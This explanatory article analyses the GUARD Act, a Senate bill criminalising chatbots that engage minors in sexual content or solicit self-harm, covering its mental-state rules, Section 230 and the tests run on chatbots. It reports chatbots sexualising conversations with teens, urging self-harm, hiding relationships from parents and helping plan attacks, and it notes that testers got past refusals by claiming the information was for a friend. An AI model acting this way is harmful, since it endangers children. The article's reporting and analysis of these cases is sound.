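# The GUARD Act's criminal penalties for chatbots that expose minors to sexual content or self-harm

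## Crimes, civil liability and online speech in American law

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a U.S. Senate bill that would make it a federal crime to offer the public an AI chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit exchanges or solicits them to harm themselves or others. The version that the Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would also require companies to keep anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the bill. Hawley introduced it on October 28, 2025, six weeks after three parents testified before a subcommittee he chairs. In the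 hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Megan Garcia says her 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on the role-play service Character.AI, and Matthew Raine says his 16-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her teenage son to injure himself, and that he now lived in a treatment center. Blumenthal later attributed the bill in part to that hearing in a statement accompanying his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*.

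Garcia told the senators that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison. But no person at Character.AI typed those messages, and American criminal law punishes people, and companies through the people who act for them, for what they do with a particular state of mind.

### Three routes to liability

Only the government can bring a criminal prosecution. The Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes and must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in American law. People who are convicted can go to prison, while companies mostly face financial penalties. A criminal record can also affect a company's licenses, contracts and reputation.

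The government can also sue for a civil penalty. The money again goes to the government, but the defendant is not convicted of a crime, and the government usually has to prove only that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Courts decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, but a jury that thought a charge about 60 percent likely to be true would have to acquit in a criminal trial and could find for the government in a civil one.

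In the third kind of case, injured people or their families sue for damages under the same preponderance standard. They can sue under the common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence and product liability, or under a statute that gives them a private right of action. The same events can support all three kinds of case, and a defendant acquitted at the criminal trial may still lose the civil cases.

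Under the reported text, prosecutors would enforce the two new crimes. The U.S. Attorney General could bring civil suits over a separate set of duties, which cover age checks, disclosures and the ban on AI companions for minors. State attorneys general could also sue over those duties, but only for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. Families would get no new right to sue.

At least one senator at the hearing leaned toward private lawsuits. Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee and later a cosponsor of the GUARD Act, spoke for a different bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm. He said the quickest way to solve the problem was to give victims "a day in court." But a company's contract with its users can obstruct a private suit. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her family's claim into arbitration,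 a private proceeding outside the courts, under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Such a contract does not bind a federal prosecutor, but a family cannot make a prosecutor bring a case and does not receive the fine if the case succeeds.

### The ladder of mental states

Most crimes combine an act with a mental state, so the same act can be a serious crime, a minor one or no crime at all depending on what the person knew or intended. The standard terms for these mental states come from the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. The Code is not federal law, but many states based their criminal codes on it, and federal courts often borrow its definitions when Congress has supplied none.

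The table follows a single event down the ladder: a shop clerk sells beer to a boy of 17.

| Mental state | Definition, following the Model Penal Code | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to do the act or cause the result, and the person knows, believes or hopes that the relevant circumstances exist | Wants teenagers to drink, and sells to this boy because he is 17 |
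| Knowledge | The person is aware that the circumstance exists, or is practically certain that the result will follow | Lives next door to the boy and knows his age, but only wants the sale |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act | Notices the school jacket, suspects that he is underage, and decides not to ask for identification |
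| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, in a gross departure from reasonable care | Never looks up from the till, when one glance would have raised the question |
| Strict liability | The law requires no mental state; the Code mostly confines this to minor offenses without prison | Checks a flawless forged license, believes it, and is liable anyway |

The boundaries that matter most for a chatbot company are those between knowledge and recklessness and between recklessness and negligence. The first is a matter of degree, since the knowing clerk is sure of the boy's age and the reckless one only suspects it. The second depends on whether the person saw the risk at all. To prove recklessness, prosecutors have to show that the defendant did, usually with emails, warnings and complaints. Negligence is easier to show in a civil suit than under the Code, because ordinary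 carelessness is enough and the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

The speakers at the hearing attributed quite different levels of fault to the companies, probably without meaning to. Hawley said of them, "They know exactly what is going on." Garcia called the rush to launch Character.AI reckless. Blumenthal compared a harmful chatbot to a car with defective brakes, which fits the lowest level of fault because a manufacturer can be held responsible for a defective product under product liability law regardless of what anyone at the company knew.

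Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires knowledge or reckless disregard but defines neither. A prosecutor could therefore succeed by proving only reckless disregard, but carelessness would not be a crime. Short descriptions of the bill can omit this requirement. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. Taken alone, that description would mean strict liability. The summary from Senator Blumenthal's office keeps the words "knowingly or recklessly".

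### How a company commits a crime

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and stand trial. But it has no mind of its own, so courts long doubted that it could commit a crime that required a particular mental state. Federal law resolved this by adopting *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a doctrine from civil suits that makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work.

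The leading Supreme Court case on corporate criminal liability is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Managers in the railroad's traffic department had arranged secret rebates for sugar shippers, a crime under the Elkins Act of 1903. The Act expressly treated the acts of a railroad's agents as the railroad's own. The company objected that a fine would in effect punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that corporations carried on most of the country's interstate business and that exempting them from criminal punishment would remove the only effective means of controlling them.

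Lower federal courts have since applied the rule to federal crimes in general. A company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee need not be senior, and a written policy against the conduct is not by itself a defense.

If Character.AI had hired a man to chat with teenagers, and he had sent Garcia's son the sexual messages she described, respondeat superior would attribute his act and intention to the company. The doctrine does not work the same way for a language model, because it transfers an agent's guilt to the employer, and a chatbot, which is neither an employee nor a legal person, has no guilt to transfer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on agents, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Delaware officials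 have proposed a legal form that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but the legal person would still be the firm.

The same gap arises under federal hacking law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the software, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, thinks the hard part is working out which person.

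A civil ruling from March 2026 dealt with whether a company knows about content its software reviewed. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over scam advertisements on Facebook, and Judge Richard Seeborg remarked that even a cursory look at one of them would have aroused suspicion. Meta answered that software had done the reviewing. Seeborg replied that the company "does not now get to claim it had no idea what was going on". In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) objects that the judge either skipped the question of when a machine "knows" something or treated automation as willful blindness, meaning deliberate avoidance of the truth, without explaining why. The objection seems right, and it has more force in a criminal case, where the prosecution has to prove the mental state beyond a reasonable doubt.

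The GUARD Act mostly avoids this difficulty. Its crimes consist of making a chatbot publicly available, which people at a company decide to do, and the required knowledge concerns what the chatbot does with minors. The chatbot itself needs no mental state. If a product manager reads reports that the company's chatbot is sending sexual messages to 14-year-olds and keeps it online, the manager has committed the act with the required knowledge, and both can be attributed to the company in the ordinary way under the 1909 rule.

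### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, gives online services a defense that a shopkeeper or a railroad lacks. It bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The libertarian magazine Reason gives the standard example, in which a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for the post and Meta is not. The defense protects against private suits and most liability under state law.

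Section 230 protection is harder for chatbot companies to claim because it covers only information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines such a provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps create something can lose protection for that thing while keeping it for the rest of the site. Lawfare uses the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. A war video posted by a user is someone else's information, but if another user asks Grok whether the video is genuine, X's own product supplies the answer. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect a company whose chatbot produced the words at issue.

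Companies can respond that the user's prompt makes the user a co-author, or that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. *Defamation by Chatbot*, in the Daily Journal, calls the second argument "remix" and predicts that it will fail where a plaintiff can show that the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The prompt argument looks stronger for a companion chatbot, where a teenager may have steered the story. It is much weaker when the chatbot raised the subject first, as Garcia testified that chatbots often do with sex.

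*Bouck* is the most direct recent ruling on generated text. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers behind the Facebook advertisements had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that adds generated text and images to an advertiser's message. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The scammers had provided the inspiration, he wrote, but the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he applied Section 230 to similar advertisements because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread what the scammers wrote. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the *Bouck* holding unprecedented. No court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful advertisement through its AI tool.

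*Bouck* may carry limited weight, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and nobody had proved what the tool wrote. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the suit after all, ruling that a federal securities statute barred it. A site also keeps Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate what users post, according to *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 decision of the same federal district court cited in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. Still, a chatbot that composes every line of its side of a conversation is further from a neutral conduit than a tool that embellishes an advertiser's draft. If the embellishment in *Bouck* fell outside Section 230, the chatbot's lines probably would too.

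A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 was not among the several defenses Character.AI had raised to the suit against it. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation claim over statements by a Google chatbot. Claims Journal reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents. The following month, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that this removes most of the law's value, which was in ending weak cases early. However, Morrison Foerster (2026) still considers it an open question whether a model's output is another's information or the company's own speech, which it describes as the central issue.

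Even if courts eventually decided that Section 230 covers text generated by chatbots, it would not protect a company from prosecution under the GUARD Act. Its first exception, 47 U.S.C. 230(e)(1), preserves the enforcement of the obscenity and child-exploitation laws and of "any other Federal criminal statute", and the GUARD Act would put its two offenses in the federal criminal code. This must be part of the appeal for Hawley, who in 2023 proposed amending Section 230 to exclude generative AI. The new crimes would achieve some of the same result without amending the 1996 law.

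But the exception does not extend to state criminal law, so a state prosecutor who charged a chatbot company with encouraging a suicide might still have to argue about who wrote the words. It does not help private plaintiffs either. In a 2016 case against the classified-advertising site Backpage, the federal appeals court in Boston held that the exception covers prosecutions but not civil suits based on a criminal statute.

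## The two criminal offenses and how the committee rewrote them

The GUARD Act's two crimes would go into title 18, the federal criminal code, as section 91 of a new chapter headed "Artificial intelligence". The reported text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), sets out both offenses in about 150 words. One concerns sexually explicit conduct, and the other is headed "Offense Relating to Physical Violence", though it lists suicide first. Under both, a person commits a crime by making an AI chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot does certain things to minors.

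### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Any "person" can commit either offense, and in federal statutes that word normally includes companies. A prosecutor could charge the company that runs a chatbot, the executive who decided to launch it, or a hobbyist who put one on a website.

The GUARD Act defines an AI chatbot broadly, as any service or application that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that are not fully predetermined. The exception for narrow tools applies only if a tool is limited to contextualized replies and cannot respond on topics outside a specified purpose. A bank's help bot built on a general language model might not qualify for the exception if a user can get it to discuss something else.

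The committee limited the duty to verify ages to AI companions, but the offenses still cover every chatbot. The maker of a general assistant that does not count as a companion would have no duty under the bill to find out which users are under 18, but could still face prosecution for what the assistant does with them.

The required mental state is knowledge or reckless disregard of how the chatbot behaves with minors. It is not obvious how a company would come to know this about software that writes something different for every user. For the sexual offense, the behavior can take two forms. In the first, the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them. The same clause covers "obscene material". In the second, the chatbot gives a minor material that erotically depicts, describes or simulates sexual images, including those described in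 section 1466A(a) of title 18, part of a federal ban on obscene drawings, cartoons and other pictures of child sexual abuse.

"Sexually explicit conduct" has the meaning it has in section 2256(2)(A), which belongs to federal child-pornography law. The definition there is a list of actual or simulated acts:

- sexual intercourse, including oral and anal intercourse
- bestiality
- masturbation
- sadistic or masochistic abuse
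- lascivious exhibition of a person's anus, genitals or pubic area

Congress wrote this list for photographs and films, and it fits a typed conversation awkwardly. Since the list already includes simulated acts, the offense literally covers a chatbot that simulates simulated intercourse. It is also unclear how a chatbot "engages" a child in any of these acts. This could mean telling the child to do something physical, or writing a sexual role-play scene with the child. The word "simulated" somewhat supports the role-play reading, which is presumably what the senators meant.

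The list is also short, and it omits some conduct that many parents would call grooming, which the bill's findings include among the risks to children. If a companion chatbot told a 13-year-old that it loved her, described kissing her and asked her to keep the relationship secret, none of that would be on the list. It would probably not be obscene either, so a prosecutor would have no case under the sexual offense unless the conversation went further.

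Read literally, the clause on images covers only a picture of a picture, because it refers to material that "depicts" a "visual depiction." A court would probably decide that it covers the picture itself, because otherwise the clause would have very little effect. But courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, a principle called the rule of lenity. A defendant could use that principle to challenge the clause, so the Senate would do well to fix the wording.

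The violence offense concerns chatbots that "solicit[], induce[], or coerce[] minors" to commit suicide, non-suicidal self-injury, "imminent unlawful physical or sexual violence", or homicide. "Imminent" appears to modify only the violence. If so, the offense would cover a chatbot that urged a boy to kill a classmate next month, but not one that urged him to beat the classmate up next month.

Neither offense requires proof that a child was harmed. Solicitation, for example, is complete once the chatbot makes the request, even if the child ignores it. Prosecutors would have to prove what the chatbot did and what the company knew about it, but not that the chatbot caused a death, which is often the hardest part of a case about a suicide. The maximum fine is also the same whether or not the child was harmed.

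A prosecutor would still need a case involving a real minor. The bill does not criminalize attempts, and federal law has no general attempt statute. If adult investigators posed as 14-year-olds and received explicit messages, the offense would not be complete, because nobody under 18 was in the conversation. Their transcripts would be good evidence of how the chatbot behaves and, if they sent them to the company, of what the company knew. One real child is probably enough even though the bill mostly uses the plural, because 1 U.S.C. 1 makes plural words in federal statutes include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise.

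Either crime is punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 "per offense", which leaves open how to count offenses when one chatbot talks to thousands of children. There is no minimum fine, and neither offense carries a prison term, even for an executive who was fully aware of the conduct.

### From the introduced text to the reported text

The offenses were quite different in the introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025). Hawley's manager's amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), replaced the whole bill, and the reported text kept the amendment's wording of the offenses.

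| Element | Introduced text | Reported text | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act (both offenses) | To "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot | To "make publicly available" a chatbot | Building or testing a chatbot is no longer enough |
| Mental state (both) | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None |
| Fact (sexual offense) | The chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors | The chatbot does what the offense describes | A mere possibility is no longer enough |
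| Whose conduct (sexual offense) | The minor engages in, describes or simulates sexual conduct | The chatbot engages the minor in it, or describes or simulates it to the minor | Explicit output counts even if the chatbot asks nothing of the child |
| Images (sexual offense) | Getting minors to create or send them | Giving them to minors | The images now travel the other way |
| Manner (sexual offense) | No limit | "Erotically", except where the chatbot "engages" minors | Leaves out clinical and educational descriptions |
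| Definition (sexual offense) | Section 2256 | Section 2256(2)(A), with obscene material added | Selects the general definition over a narrower one for certain computer-made images |
| Verbs (violence offense) | "Encourages, promotes, or coerces" | "Solicits, induces, or coerces" | Approval of the act is probably no longer enough |
| Protected person (violence offense) | Anyone | Minors | Adults lose protection |
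| Conduct urged (violence offense) | Suicide, self-injury, imminent physical or sexual violence | The same, with violence limited to "unlawful" violence and homicide added | Leaves out lawful force, such as self-defense; adds killings that are not imminent |
| Maximum fine (both) | $100,000 per offense | $250,000 per offense | Two and a half times as high |

Removing "poses a risk" from the sexual offense is probably the most important change. The violence offense never included the phrase. Every general language model poses some risk of producing sexual text for a teenager, and every large developer knows this because its own testers provoke such failures. Under the introduced text, a developer that found the problem in testing, reduced it to one conversation in a million and launched the product would still have known that the chatbot posed a risk. Read literally, that made the crime complete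 on launch day, before any minor had logged in. Prosecutors would presumably not have charged such a company, but its lawyers could not have promised that. Roll Call correctly described this part of the amendment as softening the sexual offense.

The amendment also made the sexual offense broader in one respect. The introduced text was about solicitation, so it applied only if the chatbot posed a risk of getting the minor to do something. It arguably did not cover a chatbot that sent a 12-year-old explicit stories and asked for nothing back, but the reported text clearly covers those stories.

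But the amendment also removed the clause about getting minors to "create or transmit" sexual images, and nothing in the reported text plainly replaces it. If a chatbot persuaded a girl to photograph herself, a prosecutor could argue that it had engaged her in the lascivious exhibition listed in section 2256(2)(A). If she refused, the chatbot would not have engaged her in anything, so it is hard to see what the charge would be. Other federal crimes cover adults who ask children for such pictures, but it seems odd for a bill about predatory chatbots to lose the clause that covered asking. After the vote, *The Record*'s "Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI" still described the bill as making it a crime to ask children for sexual content.

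The new offense needed the word "erotically" because it covers the chatbot's own descriptions. Without that word, explaining intercourse to a 15-year-old doing biology homework or helping an abused child put what had happened into words would count as describing sexually explicit conduct to a minor. The bill does not define "erotically". A court would probably take it to mean something like "in a way meant to arouse", which separates a textbook from pornography well enough but is less helpful when a student asks the chatbot to summarize a love scene in a novel.

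### Licensed models and published weights

Many companies that train language models do not run the chatbots that children use. Other companies pay to build companion apps on those models. Under the introduced text, the company that trained the model might have been guilty of designing or developing the chatbot. A university lab that deliberately built a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, to test tools for detecting such chatbots, would also have met every element of the introduced violence offense, even if no one outside the lab could use it.

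The reported text shifts potential criminal liability from the lab to whoever makes the chatbot publicly available, which in the companion app example is the app company. A developer that licenses its model to one customer under a private contract has not obviously made anything publicly available.

The answer is less clear for a developer that sells access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anyone with a credit card can often sign up for API access, so it seems fairly public. The reported text's age checks and disclosure duties apply to chatbots made "publicly available to end consumers", but the two offenses omit "to end consumers". Courts generally presume that Congress intends such differences, a principle the Supreme Court stated in *Russello v. United States* (1983). On that presumption, the crimes could apply to a developer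 whose customers are all programmers, while the disclosure duties would not. The omission may be a drafting mistake, and the rule of lenity would favor the developer. Still, a company that sells API access would be unwise to assume that the offenses apply only to its customers.

Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The release is public, but the weights may not count as a chatbot because they generate no responses until someone loads them into other software. The publisher could therefore argue that it released only a component and that whoever built and hosted the chatbot made it available. That argument is weaker if the publisher also hosts a demonstration page or supplies a ready-made chat program. Even if a court rejected the argument, the prosecutor would have to prove that the publisher knew or recklessly disregarded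 what the chatbot was doing with minors, and a publisher of weights rarely sees the conversations.

A supplier that the offenses don't directly cover could still be liable as an accomplice. Under 18 U.S.C. 2, anyone who aids or abets a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. A developer could be at risk if it kept supplying its model after learning that a customer's app was sending sexual messages to children. But accomplice liability generally requires intent to help the crime succeed, a stricter standard than the reckless disregard that would be enough to convict the app company.

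### Encouraging and soliciting

The new verbs in the violence offense could decide whether it covers the deaths that led to the bill. Encouraging suicide can mean just approving of it or making it seem reasonable. Soliciting it means asking or urging someone to do it, and inducing it means bringing it about by persuasion. The Record reports that a chatbot told Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, to "come home" in their last conversation. A prosecutor could call that solicitation, but would have to persuade a jury that the phrase was a request to die and that the company knew or ignored that its chatbot made such requests of minors. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him. Discussing methods with a boy who has raised the subject might count as encouraging or promoting suicide but is harder to call soliciting, and a defense lawyer would point out that the committee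 had deleted those broader verbs.

At the markup, Senator Blumenthal connected the criminal penalties with eating disorders and bullying as well as suicide, according to the transcript from his office. The reported text includes neither eating disorders nor bullying. A prosecutor might try to treat an eating disorder as "non-suicidal self-injury", which the bill does not define, but clinicians normally use that term for direct damage to the body, such as cutting.

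Limiting the violence offense to minors also excluded cases involving adults. Under the introduced text, a chatbot that spoke in favor of assisted dying to a terminally ill adult could arguably have promoted suicide. The reported text doesn't cover that conversation, or any case in which a chatbot urges a suicidal adult to end their life. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company's mental state related to minors, whereas before it was enough that the chatbot encouraged suicide in anyone.

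Many descriptions of the bill still use the old wording, probably because the committee adopted the amendment during the markup but, according to Roll Call, released it only afterwards. K-12 Dive, reporting after the vote, gave the old maximum fine of $100,000 and used the words "encourage or promote". The Record also gave the old fine. Roll Call gave the new figure and explained the change to the sexual offense, but still wrote that the penalty was for a chatbot that "encourages" minors. That word is no longer in either offense, so working out whether a particular conversation would be a crime requires the text the committee reported.

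### The April 30 markup

A markup is a meeting at which a committee debates, amends and votes on a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records that at the markup, the committee adopted Hawley's amendment by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, and then approved the bill 22-0. All 12 Republicans and all 10 Democrats voted for it, six of the 22 by proxy. By contrast, the committee approved three nominees at the same meeting by party-line votes of 12-10.

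Medill (2026), a student news service at Northwestern University, put the committee's vote on a Wednesday, but the committee's record gives Thursday, April 30. Writers can correctly cite either April 30, when the committee ordered the bill reported, or May 11, when its chairman, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, formally reported it to the Senate, depending on which step they mean.

Some of the parents who had inspired the bill watched from the audience. Hawley shared their testimonials and said, "This has got to stop." He also called the bill a "targeted, tailored effort", which describes the amended text much better than the version he had introduced six months earlier. Blumenthal predicted that the industry would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and that his colleagues would hear a lot about the First Amendment. Hawley later told Fox News Digital that the bill had already survived a "vociferous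 last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

The reservations that reached the press were mostly about age verification, not the crimes. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but said he still had questions about data privacy and security. NetChoice, a technology trade group, had urged the committee to reject the bill because it would force companies to collect sensitive identity documents that criminals could steal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, addressed the penalties more directly. It argued three days before the vote that companies facing serious liability would not "parse small distinctions" and would restrict access or block minors entirely. That was a fair prediction for an offense based on posing a risk. It applies less strongly to the reported text, though a cautious company might still decide that blocking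 minors is the simplest way to avoid liability.

The committee sent the bill to the Senate "without written report", according to the action history in wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*. Committees often publish a report explaining each section of a bill, and judges sometimes consult it when the text is unclear. No such report explains why the committee added "erotically", dropped the clause on soliciting images, or left "to end consumers" out of the offenses. A court would have to rely on the bill's text and perhaps on the differences between the two versions.

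### The House companion and the wait for a Senate vote

On the day of the markup, Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623. Moore's office published its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), in a draft dated April 28, two days before the committee adopted the amendment. The draft keeps the wording of both offenses from the Senate bill as introduced, including "design, develop, or make available", "poses a risk" and "encourages, promotes, or coerces", and it keeps the $100,000 fines. Its violence offense still protects adults. The draft is easy to mistake for the newer version because its title, like that of the reported Senate text, includes "Act of 2026".

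The sponsors' summary doesn't closely match either version. *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), an announcement from Moore's office, describes penalties for letting minors use AI companions that "solicit or produce sexual content". It omits the violence offense and suggests that the crimes involve only companions, when they cover all chatbots.

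House leaders referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *H.R. 8623 GUARD Act* lists no further step as of June 2026. Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. The House could take up the Senate's version, but if it passed its own as drafted, the phrase "poses a risk" would again be up for negotiation.

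The Senate bill became number 406 on the Senate's legislative calendar, the list of bills eligible for floor debate. The majority leader largely decides what the Senate takes up, so being on the list does not bring a vote closer. Fox News reported that Hawley had called on the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, to hold an immediate vote and had threatened to force one. A senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, but a single objection defeats the request.

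The bill has unusually broad support. Its cosponsors grew from five at introduction to 19 (13 Democrats and six Republicans) by the time the committee reported it. But by the autumn the Senate's attention had moved to the dangers of the most advanced AI models, and its leaders had no agreed plan for AI legislation. In mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Thune was working on a different AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not expect any AI measure to get a vote before the midterm elections. By then Hawley was promoting another bill, written with Blumenthal, on government testing of advanced AI.

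The GUARD Act does not appear to have had a floor vote by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then expires. Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce the bill the same week, but it would get a new number and have to go back through committee. If it becomes law, the offenses would take effect 180 days after enactment.

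## What a company must know about its chatbot to be guilty

Under both offenses, the defendant must act "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" the chatbot does something to minors that the Act forbids. This phrase suits a language model less well than it suits a plainly true or false fact, such as the age of a boy buying beer, because the same model can answer the same question safely 99 times and dangerously once. Before launch, its maker usually has at most an estimate of how often it will answer dangerously.

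Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the required mental state about two facts: that the chatbot does what the bill prohibits, and that it does so with minors. A company would not be guilty of the sexual offense if it knew that its chatbot writes erotic scenes but had seen no sign that children use it.

### How a company would know its users' ages

Under the introduced text, companies would usually have known whether a user was a minor, because every chatbot user had to open an account and complete an age check. The reported text keeps those requirements only for AI companions, so a company can offer a general assistant without requiring an account or asking users their age.

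Such a company can still find signs that a user is a minor, such as a birth date given at sign-up, a supervised account set up by a parent, or a mention of homework or an eighth-grade teacher. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* recommends that Google turn off AI search features by default for "accounts that belong to minors", which assumes that Google can identify those accounts. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag", a setting that parents could switch on to tell apps and websites that a user is underage. A company that received the flag with a message could hardly deny knowing that a child had sent it.

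Prosecutors may not need to show that the company knew any particular user's age. Most of the Act's wording concerns "minors" in general, and everyone who runs a popular assistant knows that minors use it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults used AI for mental health advice. If a chatbot writes explicit scenes in one conversation out of a thousand and holds millions of conversations with teenagers, its maker can be almost certain that some teenagers have received them. The company's best reply is that the failures are not spread evenly. For example, a stricter filter on teenagers' accounts might mean that nearly all the explicit scenes went to adults who asked for them. A company can make that argument only if it has tried to tell teenagers from adults.

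Companion apps differ because the age check that the bill requires of them would also be evidence for the defense. The U.S. Senate's reported text accepts age information from a credit card account, among other methods. If a 15-year-old passed the check with a parent's card, the company would probably not have known or recklessly disregarded that the user was a minor, at least until the child mentioned being in ninth grade.

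### What tests of chatbots have found

Most of the public evidence on how chatbots behave with minors comes from researchers who pretend to be teenagers or have software do it. SAFE-Teen, a study published in November 2026 by Stanford University and the AI evaluation company Vals AI, used a language model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 current chatbots. Clinicians wrote the 106 scenarios, and a second model scored each conversation against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. The failure rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers added an instruction telling the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager and should put safety first. Even with that instruction, the failure rates for individual chatbots ranged from 7.5% to 43.6%.

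Most of those failures would not be crimes under the GUARD Act. Many of the criteria require the chatbot to do something helpful, such as noticing a warning sign or directing the teenager to a crisis line. The chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases, with or without the added instruction. That is a serious fault in a product teenagers confide in, but a chatbot that misses a hint has not solicited anything. Another criterion forbids romantic or sexual relationships with the user. In one conversation that failed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna refused several times and then told a 14-year-old "I love you", which is far from sexually explicit conduct.

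The scoring also raises the failure rates, because the researchers ran each scenario in several versions and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them. A prosecutor would therefore be wrong to present the 43.3% as the chance of a failure in a single conversation.

The added instruction cut failures on the romantic and sexual criterion from 26% to 5%. A company that identifies which users are minors and tells the model can therefore make its chatbot much safer, but doing so also creates the proof of age that a prosecutor needs.

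Advocacy groups have run smaller tests with more dramatic results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as 13-year-olds and got harmful responses from ChatGPT in 53% of 1,200 conversations, according to its *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026). *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review from the counseling service Crisis Text Line, reports a rate of 44% for the persona struggling with self-harm, and adds that the testers got past many refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. In a later investigation, the Center found that leading chatbots had helped simulated 13-year-olds plan violent attacks. However, the offense covers soliciting, inducing or coercing minors, and helping a child who already wants to do something is not obviously any of these.

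ParentsTogether Action, a family advocacy group, tested Character.AI in 2025 with accounts that adults had registered as children aged 12 to 15. Mock and colleagues report that the chatbots encouraged the supposed children to hide relationships from their parents, and that one offered a marijuana edible to a supposed 15-year-old. Neither behavior is on the list of sexually explicit conduct.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, used teen accounts to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for its report *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The report rated the risk "Unacceptable" but acknowledged that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the test predated important safety updates. That may well be fair, but an outside test can still put a company on notice, because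 a company whose spokesperson has answered a report will struggle to claim that nobody there had heard of it. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covered more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and found that such apps were often no safer than general chatbots.

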